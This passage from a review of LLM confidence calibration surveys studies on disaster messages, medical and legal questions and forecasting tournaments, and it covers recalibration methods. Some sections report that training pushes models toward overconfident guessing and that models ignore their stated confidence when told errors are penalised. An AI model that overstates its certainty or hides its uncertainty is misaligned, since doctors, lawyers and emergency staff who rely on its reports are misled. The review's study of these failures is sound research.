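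Many of the confidence figures were exactly 100%, which the researchers attribute to LLMs' known tendency to overstate their confidence. The figures also express the model's confidence in its plausibility rating, not in whether the event happened. A model could be 95% confident that a report of a collapsed building is implausible, and an officer in a hurry could easily misread that as 95% confidence in the report.

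An implausible report can also be true. In March 2025, an earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise building in Bangkok, far from the epicentre, while the rest of the city had little structural damage. Douglas and colleagues point out that a system relying on regional estimates might at first rate reports of the collapse as implausible. Such reports would probably be grouped with confidently stated rumours, so somebody would have to check the whole group before discarding it. PAGER is most useful for confirming damage expected from the shaking, but rescuers may most need to hear about the exceptions.

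A retrospective test seems feasible. Researchers could take posts that name a particular building or bridge, look up its condition in later damage surveys, and compare that with the ratings. This would show whether high-confidence ratings are right more often than low-confidence ones.

### Putting a forecast into words

An LLM may also have to explain another system's forecast. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested nine models on this in July 2026, with floods as one of six scenarios. Each prompt contained 100 sampled probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The model had to choose one of seven descriptions for the likelihood of the event, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty of the forecast, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

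Suppose two forecasts give the same likelihood of a flood, centred on 45%. Nearly all the sampled values lie between 31% and 59% in the first forecast, and between 42% and 48% in the second. A reader should be able to tell from the wording that the second is less uncertain.

The study calls its score "calibration", but it doesn't compare confidence with outcomes. It measures whether stronger words go with larger numbers, and it penalises a model that uses only some of the available words:

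$$\text{score} = \frac{J}{J_{\max}} \times \frac{\ln w}{\ln 7}.$$

Here *J*/*J*<sub>max</sub> is the share of forecast pairs in the right order, counting only pairs that received different descriptions and counting ties as half. *w* is the number of different descriptions the model used. A model that used all seven descriptions, always in the right order, would score 1.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model exceeded 0.40 for uncertainty. The models described nearly everything as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". Giving them the exact figures behind each forecast did not help, which suggests that the errors came from word choice rather than arithmetic.

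An uncertainty score below 0.40 doesn't show that a model's choices were worse than random. A model that picked at random from all seven descriptions would score about 0.5, but one that used only two of them, in perfect order, would score ln 2/ln 7, or 0.36. The models may also have avoided the stronger words because even the most uncertain forecasts were fairly narrow, like the range from 31% to 59%, and "completely uncertain" would have described any of them poorly. When the researchers scored the same answers against the variance of each forecast, a more usual measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

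A reader who sees "somewhat certain" on almost every forecast still can't tell the firm ones from the shaky ones. Likelihood wording was more reliable, at least for GPT-5.4. Its words differed by an average of eight percentage points from the midpoints of the ranges that experts assign to them, compared with 24 to 41 points for the other models. But the lowest likelihoods in the test were 5% and 15%, so the results don't show how a model would word the difference between 2% and 8%, and an evacuation might depend on that difference. An agency that has the number can print it beside the word, or use ordinary software to choose the word from a fixed table.

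### Exam questions about disasters

*DisasterQA* (Rawat, 2024) was an early attempt to measure both knowledge and confidence. Its 707 multiple-choice questions come from quiz sites, videos and online documents. For four of the five models he tested, Rawat took the token probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. He also tried several prompting methods, including one that placed three worked examples before each question.

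| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Average confidence with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 76% | 70% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 79% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 97% | 98% |

Llama's confidence was far too high and GPT-4 Turbo's was far too low. GPT-4 Turbo's low figures might partly reflect the method, which used the second-last token on the assumption that it was the answer. Adding worked examples to the prompt changed every model's accuracy by less than two points but cut GPT-4o's confidence by 27 points. An agency that rewrites its prompt should therefore test the confidence figures again, even if the answers are as accurate as before.

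These averages don't show whether the models were more confident when they were right, so even GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures could have been useless for finding errors. Some of the official answers also look doubtful. According to one, the extreme risk zone of an erupting volcano extends only 100 metres, and a model that chose a larger distance was marked wrong.

Models have since improved greatly on such questions. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,000 multiple-choice and 1,000 open-ended questions about eight types of disaster. GPT-5.2 answered 93.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with no passage in the prompt, and 96.7% when the prompt included the passage with the answer and four distracting ones. With the right passage alone, both GPT-5.2 and Qwen-3-8B, an open model small enough to run on local hardware, reached 99.65%.

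Knowledge of the subject is therefore no longer the main obstacle, at least for questions with a clear answer in a document. Answers to open-ended questions are less complete. With the distracting passages present, GPT-5.2 covered 93.5% of the key points experts had listed, and it occasionally left out details such as casualty figures.

Chen and colleagues scored accuracy and completeness but not confidence, although their design would suit a confidence test well. A useful confidence score should fall when the prompt contains distracting passages and fall further when the model has to rely on memory. Researchers could also add a condition that the benchmark doesn't include, where the prompt contains the distracting passages but not the right one. An emergency manager searching a hundred situation reports will often face that case, and the model's best response might be to decline to answer.

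### Reviewers, new events and other languages

Dela Cruz and colleagues say their estimates are probably too optimistic because all the results for check sets assume a perfect reviewer. In the example with 1,000 messages, suppose the officer corrects 64 of the 80 errors in the check set but wrongly changes six of the model's correct answers. That leaves 92 errors instead of 70, and accuracy is 90.8% instead of 93%. An officer who was right about 60% of the check set would not improve accuracy, because the model was right about 120 of those 200 messages. Check sets tend to collect ambiguous messages, so reviewers are also likely to find them harder than average.

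Nobody in these tests made a decision under time pressure. The method is also harder to use on a live feed, because nobody can identify the least certain 20% of messages until all of them have arrived. The officer would instead need a fixed cut-off, such as reading every message with a confidence below 85%. This works only if a given confidence level corresponds to roughly the same accuracy from hour to hour, which the studies of tweets did not examine.

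Performance also varied widely between disasters. On the aid task, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 66% for the Pakistan earthquake to 87% for the floods in India, and an agency wouldn't know in advance how accurate the model would be. The tweets date from 2019 or earlier, so the models may have seen some of them, or news about the same disasters, in training. A new kind of event could be harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of general tasks, found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. If the same is true of disasters, confidence figures will be least reliable for unfamiliar kinds of events.

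The tests also used English almost exclusively. Terranova and colleagues found better calibration in English than in most other languages, so the results probably overstate how well calibrated the models would be in a multilingual city. English tweets may also come from different people than tweets in local languages. The English tweets about the Nepal earthquake included one praising a cartoon about it and another estimating the cost of reconstruction. A message from someone trapped in a village would more likely be in Nepali.

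Researchers want LLMs to do more than sort tweets and answer exam questions. The survey by Lei, Dong and colleagues (2025), *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management*, also covers drafting warnings, planning evacuations, estimating floodwater depth from photographs and extracting locations from posts. Location extraction may be the most urgent of these to test, since a wrong location can misdirect a rescue, and none of the tests described here measured a model's confidence in an address.

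## Tests of model confidence in medicine, law and forecasting

Medicine and law provide more evidence about stated confidence than disaster response does, because exam boards, hospitals and courts keep records of the right answers. Forecasting tournaments use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training.

### Medical exam questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, a second prompt asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

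| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident. Calibration varied even more between specialties than between models. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A clinic that relied on the overall ECE would trust the models too much on preventive medicine. The researchers did not control for difficulty, so the gap between specialties may exist because the preventive medicine questions were harder or more ambiguous.

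Some of the measured error is also due to chance. Boie and colleagues calculated ECE from 100 answers at a time and then averaged the results. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 90% confidence would still show an ECE of about 0.024 on 100 questions, and more if its answers fell into several bins. The true calibration error of the two best models may therefore be lower than 0.06.

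An ECE of 0.10 can result from too little confidence as well as too much. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 85% confidence has this ECE, so the researchers' interpretation of it as at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in ten doesn't follow.

### Repeated answers on ultrasound cases

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured discrimination as well as calibration. The study used 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society's website and ran each one 20 times through four models. It compared the confidence the model stated in its first answer, the share of runs that agreed, and a score that multiplies that share by the average stated confidence. If 12 of the 20 runs choose the same diagnosis with an average confidence of 80%, the score is 0.6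 × 80% = 48%.

Each cell below gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, followed by the ECE.

| Model | Accuracy of first answer | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 / 0.21 | 0.79 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.74 / 0.21 | 0.77 / 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 / 0.34 | 0.67 / 0.30 | 0.68 / 0.19 |
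| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.36 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and scored well above the website's human users, whose median was 59%. But its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its errors. A radiologist who checked its least confident answers would have been little better at finding errors than one who checked answers at random. Agreement among its answers was a much better guide to which were wrong. For Claude, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than agreement did.

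The combined score did best overall, but Han and colleagues devised it on these same 94 cases, so it needs testing on new ones. Its calibration is better partly because multiplying two figures below 100% always gives a lower figure, which helps any overconfident model but would harm an underconfident one. The repeated runs are also slow. Twenty runs of GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes per case, although ten were about as informative.

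*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared methods for estimating confidence on a much larger set of 347,496 answers in high-stakes fields. The answers came from six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. No existing method consistently achieved both good calibration and good discrimination, and the more elaborate methods did not reliably beat simple ones.

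### Predicting a complication of brain haemorrhage

Doctors also need probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. Some patients lose blood supply to part of the brain several days after one type of brain haemorrhage. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two experienced intensive care specialists at predicting this, using the records of 216 patients at a hospital in Antalya, Turkey. The model and the specialists estimated each patient's risk from data available on day one, then again with data from days three and five.

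The main analysis covered 201 patients, of whom 60 had the complication. AUROC is the chance that a patient who developed the complication had a higher estimated risk than one who did not. The model's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.75 and the specialists' was 0.71 to 0.76. The model was about as good as the specialists, although its day-one result fell short of the researchers' standard for equivalence when they rounded its estimates to the four broad ranges the specialists had used. An existing score based on brain swelling in the first scan had an AUROC of 0.72, which the model did not significantly beat.

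The model's risk estimates were roughly calibrated, though somewhat too high by day five. Their Brier scores were 0.183 to 0.189, where lower is better. Giving every patient the average risk of 30% would have scored 0.21, so the estimates carried some information, but not much.

Ay and colleagues also had the model state its confidence in each risk estimate. Its stated confidence averaged about 74% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong, so a doctor could hardly use it to tell which predictions to doubt. The researchers also warn that about a quarter of the predictions with at least 75% confidence were wrong, but this is weaker evidence that the confidence figure is unhelpful, because a calibrated model would also be wrong a quarter of the time at 75%. The stated confidence also varied more than the risk estimate when the researchers repeated the question. A doctor would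 do better to use the estimated risk and ignore the model's confidence in it.

The model labelled between 3% and 12% of the patients who developed the complication "low risk", compared with 12% to 23% for the specialists. But it also gave that label to fewer of the patients who did not develop it, 31% against about 53% for the specialists. The difference came from a more cautious threshold, not from a better ability to tell the two groups apart. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with that of an unnecessary scan and extra monitoring.

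### Guidelines that sound firmer than they are

A doctor who asks a chatbot for advice will usually see its confidence expressed in words instead of percentages. Medical guidelines grade their recommendations as strong or weak. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 preserves this difference. They wrote a short clinical case for each of 59 statements in four European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps. Three specialists then judged the content of each answer and whether its wording matched the strength of the recommendation and the evidence.

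The content was right in 54 of the 59 answers, but the wording was suitably cautious or firm in only 44. For weak recommendations, it matched in just five of 15. A typical fault was to write that a doctor "should" do something that the guideline merely suggests. (The published subgroup counts do not all add up to 44, but the shortfall for weak recommendations is far too large for this to explain.)

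In a second prompt, the researchers told the model to adjust its wording to the strength of the recommendation and the evidence. The wording then matched in 56 cases. This suggests that the model could usually produce the right wording but did not by default. A busy doctor might not think to add the instruction. The researchers also asked each question only once.

### Legal questions

Older models were consistently overconfident about US case law. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four of them direct questions about randomly chosen federal cases, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. The share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Expected calibration error was 0.057 for Google's PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four but only the third best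 calibrated.

PaLM 2 also shows that a model can have a low ECE and still be of little use. When Dahl and colleagues asked it for the citations of district court cases, it got practically all of them wrong, but its ECE on that task was about 0.002 because its confidence was also close to zero. The researchers had extracted that confidence themselves, and a lawyer using a chatbot would have seen only the citation, not the model's low confidence in it.

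Newer chatbots make fewer errors but can still be very confident when they are wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots in early 2026 on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law, asking for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

| Chatbot | Right answers | Average confidence | Wrong answers | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 |
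|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 8.8 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 9.1 | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI gave all 19 of its wrong answers a confidence of 9 or 10, so checking only the answers it rated 8 or below would have caught none of them. The chatbots did worst on ten scenarios about recent law, mainly a 2018 amendment on when courts must enforce a contract. In one, Perplexity invented a seven-day notice period where the statute requires 30 days. The test was small, and its prompt probably raised the confidence scores by telling the chatbots to act as a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict.

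In practice, the right authority may not be among the cases a lawyer has found. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models recognize this situation, using 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose which of five holdings, or points of law, the court cited it for. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six ordinary LLMs, mostly cheap ones on low reasoning settings, picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the passages where none was right.

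Demir also tested four "decision models", LLM-based systems that appeared in September 2026 and return a probability for each option instead of text. One of them, TypeSafe's Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the passages with no right answer, the lowest rate of any model tested. But it chose "none of these" for 26% of the passages that did have a right answer, while every ordinary LLM did so for under 8%. The four models' probabilities for "none of these" separated passages with a right answer from those without one with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89, so a law firm could choose its own threshold.

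Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone produced a wrong citation in 18.4% of passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if Perplexity's decision model agreed, the figure fell to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. In 1,000 passages, that means 90 fewer wrong citations and 97 more unnecessary checks. The trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary check, and judges have sanctioned lawyers for false citations.

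### Easy tests, hard tests

Some tests have found stated confidence quite informative. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) gave 20 models 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, using three prompts for each question, and asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. More than 90% of the answers in the most confident group were right, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence did. Godoy concludes that the models were well calibrated and that low confidence could be used to choose which answers people check. The exams are public, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which could make both accuracy and confidence look better than they would on new questions.

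*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models were poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.47 and 0.85. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an ECE of 0.50. Its average stated confidence was 89%, which implies that it was right about 40% of the time.

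Much of this contrast could come from the difficulty of the questions. If a model states about 89% confidence on every question, it will be overconfident by 49 points on a test where it scores 40% and underconfident by six points on one where it scores 95%. Michael and colleagues found this pattern across 11 models. The effect of difficulty also means that a model's ECE can improve without the model getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. At an average confidence of 89%, a model with that score would be overconfident by only about 15 points.

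Models are still poorly calibrated on some questions written to expose the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished questions, including some that nobody could know the answer to. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a program that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. With four options, such a program would state 25% each time and score 0.1875.

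An agency should therefore ask how hard the test questions were before it relies on a published calibration figure.

### Forecasting tournaments

The strongest evidence that LLM-based systems can produce good probabilities comes from forecasting. Metaculus, a platform for predicting future events, runs tournaments that compare automated forecasters, or bots, with professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. By spring 2026, when 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, the professionals were only narrowly ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points for the summer, a statistical tie.

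Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a yes/no question, this is 100 × ln *p*, and the comparison depends on the difference between the two sides' scores. Suppose that events of a certain type happen 90% of the time. A forecaster who gives them 90% will average

$$100 \times (0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx -32.5,$$

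while one who gives them 99% will average

$$100 \times (0.9 \ln 0.99 + 0.1 \ln 0.01) \approx -47.0.$$

The overconfident forecaster loses more than 14 points per question, so bots that overconfident would struggle to tie with professionals. But the tie doesn't prove that the bots are equally well calibrated, because the score also rewards discrimination. A slightly overconfident bot could make up the loss by being better informed.

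A typical bot is a program built around one or more LLMs. Unlike a chatbot that answers once, it searches for recent news, requests several separate forecasts and takes their average or median. Suppose five runs give an event probabilities of 99%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 60%, and the event doesn't happen. A user who asked once and got 99% would score −461, but the median forecast of 80% would score −161. The team comparison then combines ten bots, which cancels out more of the individual errors.

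The software around the model seems to matter a great deal. After a tournament in autumn 2025, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers and concluded that, when everyone uses leading models, choices about this software make a much larger difference. Developers also get regular feedback they can use to correct their bots, because every question eventually has a known outcome. By contrast, a duty officer who asks a chatbot for the chance of a flood gets a single answer, rather than an average of several, from a system that may never have been scored on floods.

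A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, suggests the same conclusion. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate their performance, and it warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

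Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company, which sells superforecasters' services, argues that an AI tied to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while a good human forecaster can ignore news that shouldn't change the forecast. It also cites the large leads that professionals used to have on Metaculus, but the 2026 results have made that argument out of date. The company is still right that Metaculus questions cover short-term events. Success on questions that resolve within months is little evidence of skill at estimating the probability of a once-in-a-century flood.

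### How training can spoil calibration

An LLM can be fairly well calibrated after its initial training and become less so later. In the initial stage, the model learns to predict the next token in existing text, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that, in a certain context, answer A follows 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model gives A a probability of *p*, its average score is

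$$0.7 \ln p + 0.3 \ln(1-p),$$

which is highest at *p* = 0.7. The best strategy is to match the true frequencies.

Later training often rewards the model simply for a right answer. If A is right 70% of the time, the average reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is highest at *p* = 1. The model gains by always choosing A, and its token probabilities then no longer show that A is wrong three times in ten. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its earlier version, so the shift is seldom complete. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, list right-or-wrong rewards among the causes of poor calibration.

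Preference training can have a similar effect. Raters compare answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. If the raters favour a decisive tone or agreement with their own views, the model learns to write that way whether or not the evidence justifies it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which documented that preference training harmed calibration, and work in which models trained to follow instructions were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

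Benchmarks reward guessing when they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing on all of them earns 20 points on average and declining earns none. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to make the model guess, even though this adds an average of 80 false answers. A penalty for errors would change this, but Hu and colleagues note that a model trained to decline may withhold answers it could have given correctly.

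Calibration can improve between releases despite these causes. In the tests by Boie and colleagues, GPT-5 had half the calibration error of the older GPT-4o, and the larger models in the GPT-5 family were better calibrated than the smallest.

### Whether models act on their stated confidence

Even a useful confidence figure may have no effect on what the model does. Wang and colleagues tested this by telling models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining scored zero. With confidence *c*, answering is worthwhile when

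$$c - \lambda(1-c) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A model should answer only when its confidence is above 50% if a wrong answer loses one point, above 91% if it loses ten and above 99% if it loses 100. The researchers varied this penalty from 0.1 to 100 points on Humanity's Last Exam and two easier tests.

The models answered almost every question, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, so it should have declined most questions when the penalty was ten or more. Its choices to answer or decline were consistent with its stated confidence and the penalty only 19% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed very little for any of them.

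Ordinary software that applied the rule to the models' stated confidence did much better than the models' own choices. Wang and colleagues scaled the scores so that a wrong answer lost slightly less than one point. At high penalties, GPT-5-nano averaged −0.688 per question with its own choices and −0.004 with the rule. The rule improved the scores of all ten models, but all remained below zero, so declining every question would have scored better. The stated confidence was informative but too high to be safe when errors were heavily penalized.

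Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have based their choices on an internal estimate that differs from the stated figure. Either way, an agency can't assume that describing the consequences of a mistake in the prompt will make a model decline to answer. If a sorting system is meant to pass every message below 95% confidence to a person, the agency's software has to enforce that cut-off.

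### What developers publish

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the reports on nine model families. They describe their review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. The review covered both commercial models and open ones such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, but it predates the leading companies' autumn 2026 models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

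They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, and that academic reviewers treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. For multiple-choice tests, this would require little more than the second prompt that Boie and colleagues used.

Until developers do this, buyers have to depend on outside researchers, who tend to publish after newer models are out. When Boie and colleagues published their medical tests of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were already available. A hospital choosing between the newer models could not assume that the calibration figures for the older ones still applied.

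## Attempts to make model confidence more reliable

If an agency finds that its model is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, it can correct for this without waiting for a better model. The simplest method takes a few hours of labelling and a few lines of code. Others require several times as many requests to the model or access to its internal workings.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated confidence using its observed accuracy. Staff run past messages through the model and record, for each one, the stated confidence and whether the model chose the right queue. Software fits a curve to these pairs, and the screen then shows the corrected figure.

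The best-known curve, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable number, *T* (which has nothing to do with the setting that controls randomness in a model's output):

$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \quad \text{where } \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c} \text{ and } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so dividing it by *T* = 2 takes the square root of the odds. A stated confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Similarly, 80% (4 to 1) becomes 67% (2 to 1). The software sets *T* to the value that gives the lowest error on the labelled cases.

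Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that if corrected confidence always rises with stated confidence, the correction changes neither the AUROC nor the sets of messages that a cut-off can select for checking. A message with a stated confidence of 90% still ranks above one at 80%, so the duty officer would read the same messages in the same order as before.

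Temperature scaling also can't move a confidence figure from above 50% to below it. Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model from Google, answered only 25.5% of school science questions correctly while stating high confidence. Temperature scaling reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.687 to 0.262 but could not reduce it further. Shen tested 11 open models on two question sets and found this problem in eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set.

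Platt scaling solves it by adding a second number:

$$\hat c = \sigma\bigl(a \operatorname{logit}(c) + b\bigr).$$

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −ln 3, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 and then 1 to 1, so 90% becomes 50%. The method reduced Gemma 3 1B's ECE to 0.030, but its AUROC was still 0.516, so the corrected figures were accurate on average and almost useless for finding errors. A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function instead of a smooth curve. It did about as well on ECE but merged an average of 20 confidence levels into five, which creates ties when an officer needs a ranking.

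Correcting a model's confidence requires a modest number of labels. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, corrected the token probabilities of answers to maths problems and found that 50 labelled examples helped substantially. Easier tests needed more, because a small sample contains few errors to learn from. If a model is right 90% of the time, fifty messages will include only about five errors. Ma and colleagues suggest sampling more of the errors, though an agency that did this would have to weight the cases to account for the oversampling, or its corrected figures would be too low.

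A correction that works for one model can harm another. When Ma and colleagues fitted a correction to a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model on the same test, Llama's ECE rose by 0.458 with isotonic regression and 0.658 with Platt scaling. A correction learned on hard problems usually made calibration worse on easy ones. Shen found that using one temperature per task was hardly better than using a single temperature for everything, while using one for each combination of model and task halved the error. An agency should therefore refit its correction whenever the vendor changes the model.

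### Checking each claim

A corrected figure for a whole summary still doesn't tell the officer which statement to doubt. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, from August 2026, gives each statement its own figure in five steps:

1. The model writes an answer and, optionally, several alternatives.
2. A cheaper model splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words and replaces pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
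3. A verifier examines each claim. It can be another LLM or a system that searches documents or the web.
4. Software converts the verdict to a number from 0 to 1 and can blend it with the share of alternative answers that contain the same claim.
5. Temperature or Platt scaling corrects the numbers.

With four claims, this takes about six model calls: one to answer, one to split the answer into claims and four to verify them. Splitting also introduces errors in up to about 12% of claims.

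On trivia questions, the method gave GPT-4o an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.623 compared with 0.765, so its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The GPT-4o results also relied entirely on agreement among alternative answers, which the estimate of six calls does not include. For two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the method's ECE was higher than with no correction.

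On questions that contain a false premise or invite a common misconception, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. The error was higher because the model stated the same falsehoods fluently and the checks reflected its mistaken confidence. Cross-examination, in which one model questions another to expose contradictions, reduced ECE to 0.112 but takes about ten calls.

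Claims are easier to check in a flood centre than in a trivia test because the verifier can compare each one with the original messages. This could catch a summary that changes 14 Mill Lane to 41 Mill Lane, but it would not help if the caller gave the wrong address.

### Reading the model's own estimate

A model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token, can contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence figure it writes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that Gemma 3 27B evaluates an answer while producing it, before anyone asks how confident it is, and that this evaluation contains information missing from the token probabilities.

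In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Miao and Ungar used activations to correct stated confidence in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times, then fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict the share of right answers from the activations before the model started to answer. For one Qwen model, the predictions correlated with the true share at 0.80. The pattern of activations that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the pattern that predicted stated confidence, which would explain why stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

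To change the model's stated confidence, Miao and Ungar first used 11 prompts to make it express levels of confidence from very low to very high. They then subtracted its average activations when it expressed low confidence from its average activations when it expressed high confidence. Adding this difference to the model's activations raises its stated confidence, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. If the probe estimates a 40% chance of success on a new question, software adds or subtracts enough of this difference that the model should state about 40%.

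On maths problems, this steering reduced ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These results averaged 50 confidence statements per question, which would be expensive for a busy emergency centre. An agency with a working probe could skip the steering and display the probe's estimate directly.

Ordinary recalibration may work as well as correcting confidence from inside the model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), another attempt at internal correction, compares steering with standard methods. Across four pairings of a small model and a test, it reports ECEs of 0.008 to 0.036 for Platt scaling and 0.020 to 0.103 for the best steering. Platt scaling needs no access to activations, but it can't improve discrimination, which a probe could.

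Users of closed models can't use a probe or steering because they only exchange text with the company's servers and can't read or change the model's activations. The company could offer a probe's estimate as part of its service. Otherwise, an agency can use these methods only if it runs an open model on hardware it controls.

### Rewarding the model for declining

Abstention can be as simple as a cut-off in the agency's software, but a prompt can also encourage the model to decline. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With confidence *c*, answering pays when

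$$c - (1-c) > 0.4, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c > 0.7.$$

The points exist only in the prompt, and no model is trained. Whenever a model declined to answer, the researchers made it guess anyway, to check whether it had declined the right questions. The table shows results for questions about obscure facts. The last column gives the error rate when software, instead of the model, withholds the same share of answers, based on the model's stated confidence.

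| Model | Wrong with a plain prompt | Share answered with I-CALM | Wrong among those | Wrong with a software cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 56% | 36% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44% | 71% | 32% | 33% |
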